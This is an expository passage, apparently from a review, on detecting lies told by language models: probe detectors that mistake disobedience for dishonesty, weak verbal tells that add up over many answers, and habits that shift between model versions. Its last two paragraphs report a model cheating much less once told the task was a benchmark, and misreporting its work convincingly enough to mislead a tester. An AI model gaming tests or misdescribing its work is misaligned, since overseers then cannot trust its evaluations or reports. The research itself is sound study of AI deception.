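Results on Liars' Bench, an earlier collection of prompted and trained lies, were similarly discouraging. *Did you lie?* reports that detectors using follow-up questions or internal activity were near chance in many of the collection's settings. Some of the field's apparent failures to detect lies may instead be correct judgments that the model is not lying. *Did you lie?* examined seven families of models that others had trained to deceive and found limited evidence that most of them represented their false statements as false.

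When researchers ask a model to lie, detectors can also learn to recognize something other than the lying. Von Klinski and colleagues tested eight published detectors that read a model's internal activity, using false statements by models playing characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. When the true answers came from an ordinary assistant and the false ones from a character, most of the detectors had AUCs between 0.86 and 0.94 on one model. But a detector could separate these answers by recognizing the instruction to play a character.

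The researchers therefore placed both true and false answers after the same instruction. Several detectors then did much worse, and one fell from 0.90 to 0.33. A further test showed one likely reason. The model had to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The detectors compared "(13)", which is correct but breaks the formatting rule, with "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. Nearly all of them tended to rate the wrong answers that followed the rule as more truthful. They had apparently learned to recognize disobedience, which often accompanies dishonesty in their training examples.

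Von Klinski and colleagues avoided this confusion by training a new detector partly on examples in which the instructions demanded a wrong answer, so that obeying instructions was no longer correlated with telling the truth. Its AUC was 0.98 when true and false answers followed the same instruction. Someone who learned a model's "tells" from games could make a similar mistake, although these detectors do not read text as a person does. For example, the model might hedge often because it is playing a nervous suspect, but not hedge at all when it lies about a product.

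### Learning one model's habits

A stranger may tell you only one or two lies, which is too few for you to learn how that person lies. But a popular model talks to millions of people, and researchers can collect thousands of its lies and honest answers. In principle, they could find a habit too subtle for any one user to notice and tell everyone about it.

Even a weak sign of lying can become useful when it is counted over many answers. In Candussio and colleagues' game, the guilty model hedged in 30 percent of its answers and the innocent one in 17 percent. Checking whether a single answer contains a hedge gives an AUC of only 0.565. If these rates held over 40 unrelated answers from each model, the guilty model would hedge in 12 answers on average and the innocent one in about 7. Comparing the totals would then give an AUC of about 0.92.

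The calculation assumes that a model stays guilty or innocent for all 40 answers. A high total would show that the model's instructions or role had probably changed, but not which answer was a lie. A model that told one lie and gave 39 honest answers would have nearly the same total as an honest model.

Ordinary users would also have trouble discovering such habits themselves, since they seldom get the kind of feedback that Zhou and colleagues' participants received after every round. Researchers or developers would therefore have to find the habits and either publish them or build software that checks for them.

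A published verbal habit would help readers spot lies only while models kept it. Pacchiardi and colleagues' follow-up questions worked on several unfamiliar models, which suggests that different models' lies may share some marks. But the same general method was close to useless on the trained lies in *Did you lie?*, so a mark shared across models can still be absent when the lie has a different origin. In Cui and colleagues' Werewolf games, the clearest difference in wording depended largely on a single Chinese word, so even translating the text might remove it.

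Evidence from recent models suggests that other habits can change quickly too. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the tester peralice (2026) measured how often two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable cheated on a task designed to tempt them. When a line was added describing the task as part of a benchmark, Fable 5.1's cheating rate fell only from 57 to 53 percent, while Fable 5.2's fell from 34 to 7 percent. These figures concern cheating, not wording, and peralice calls the work very tentative. They still show that a pattern in one version may not hold in the next, and that one sentence in a prompt can change it.

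In the same tests, an experienced reader believed a false account. An automated grader had marked some of Fable 5.2's work as cheating, but the model's description of its work was so convincing that peralice at first suspected the grader had bugs. Closer inspection showed that the numbers in the description differed slightly from those in the model's code, and that the difference affected what the solution did.
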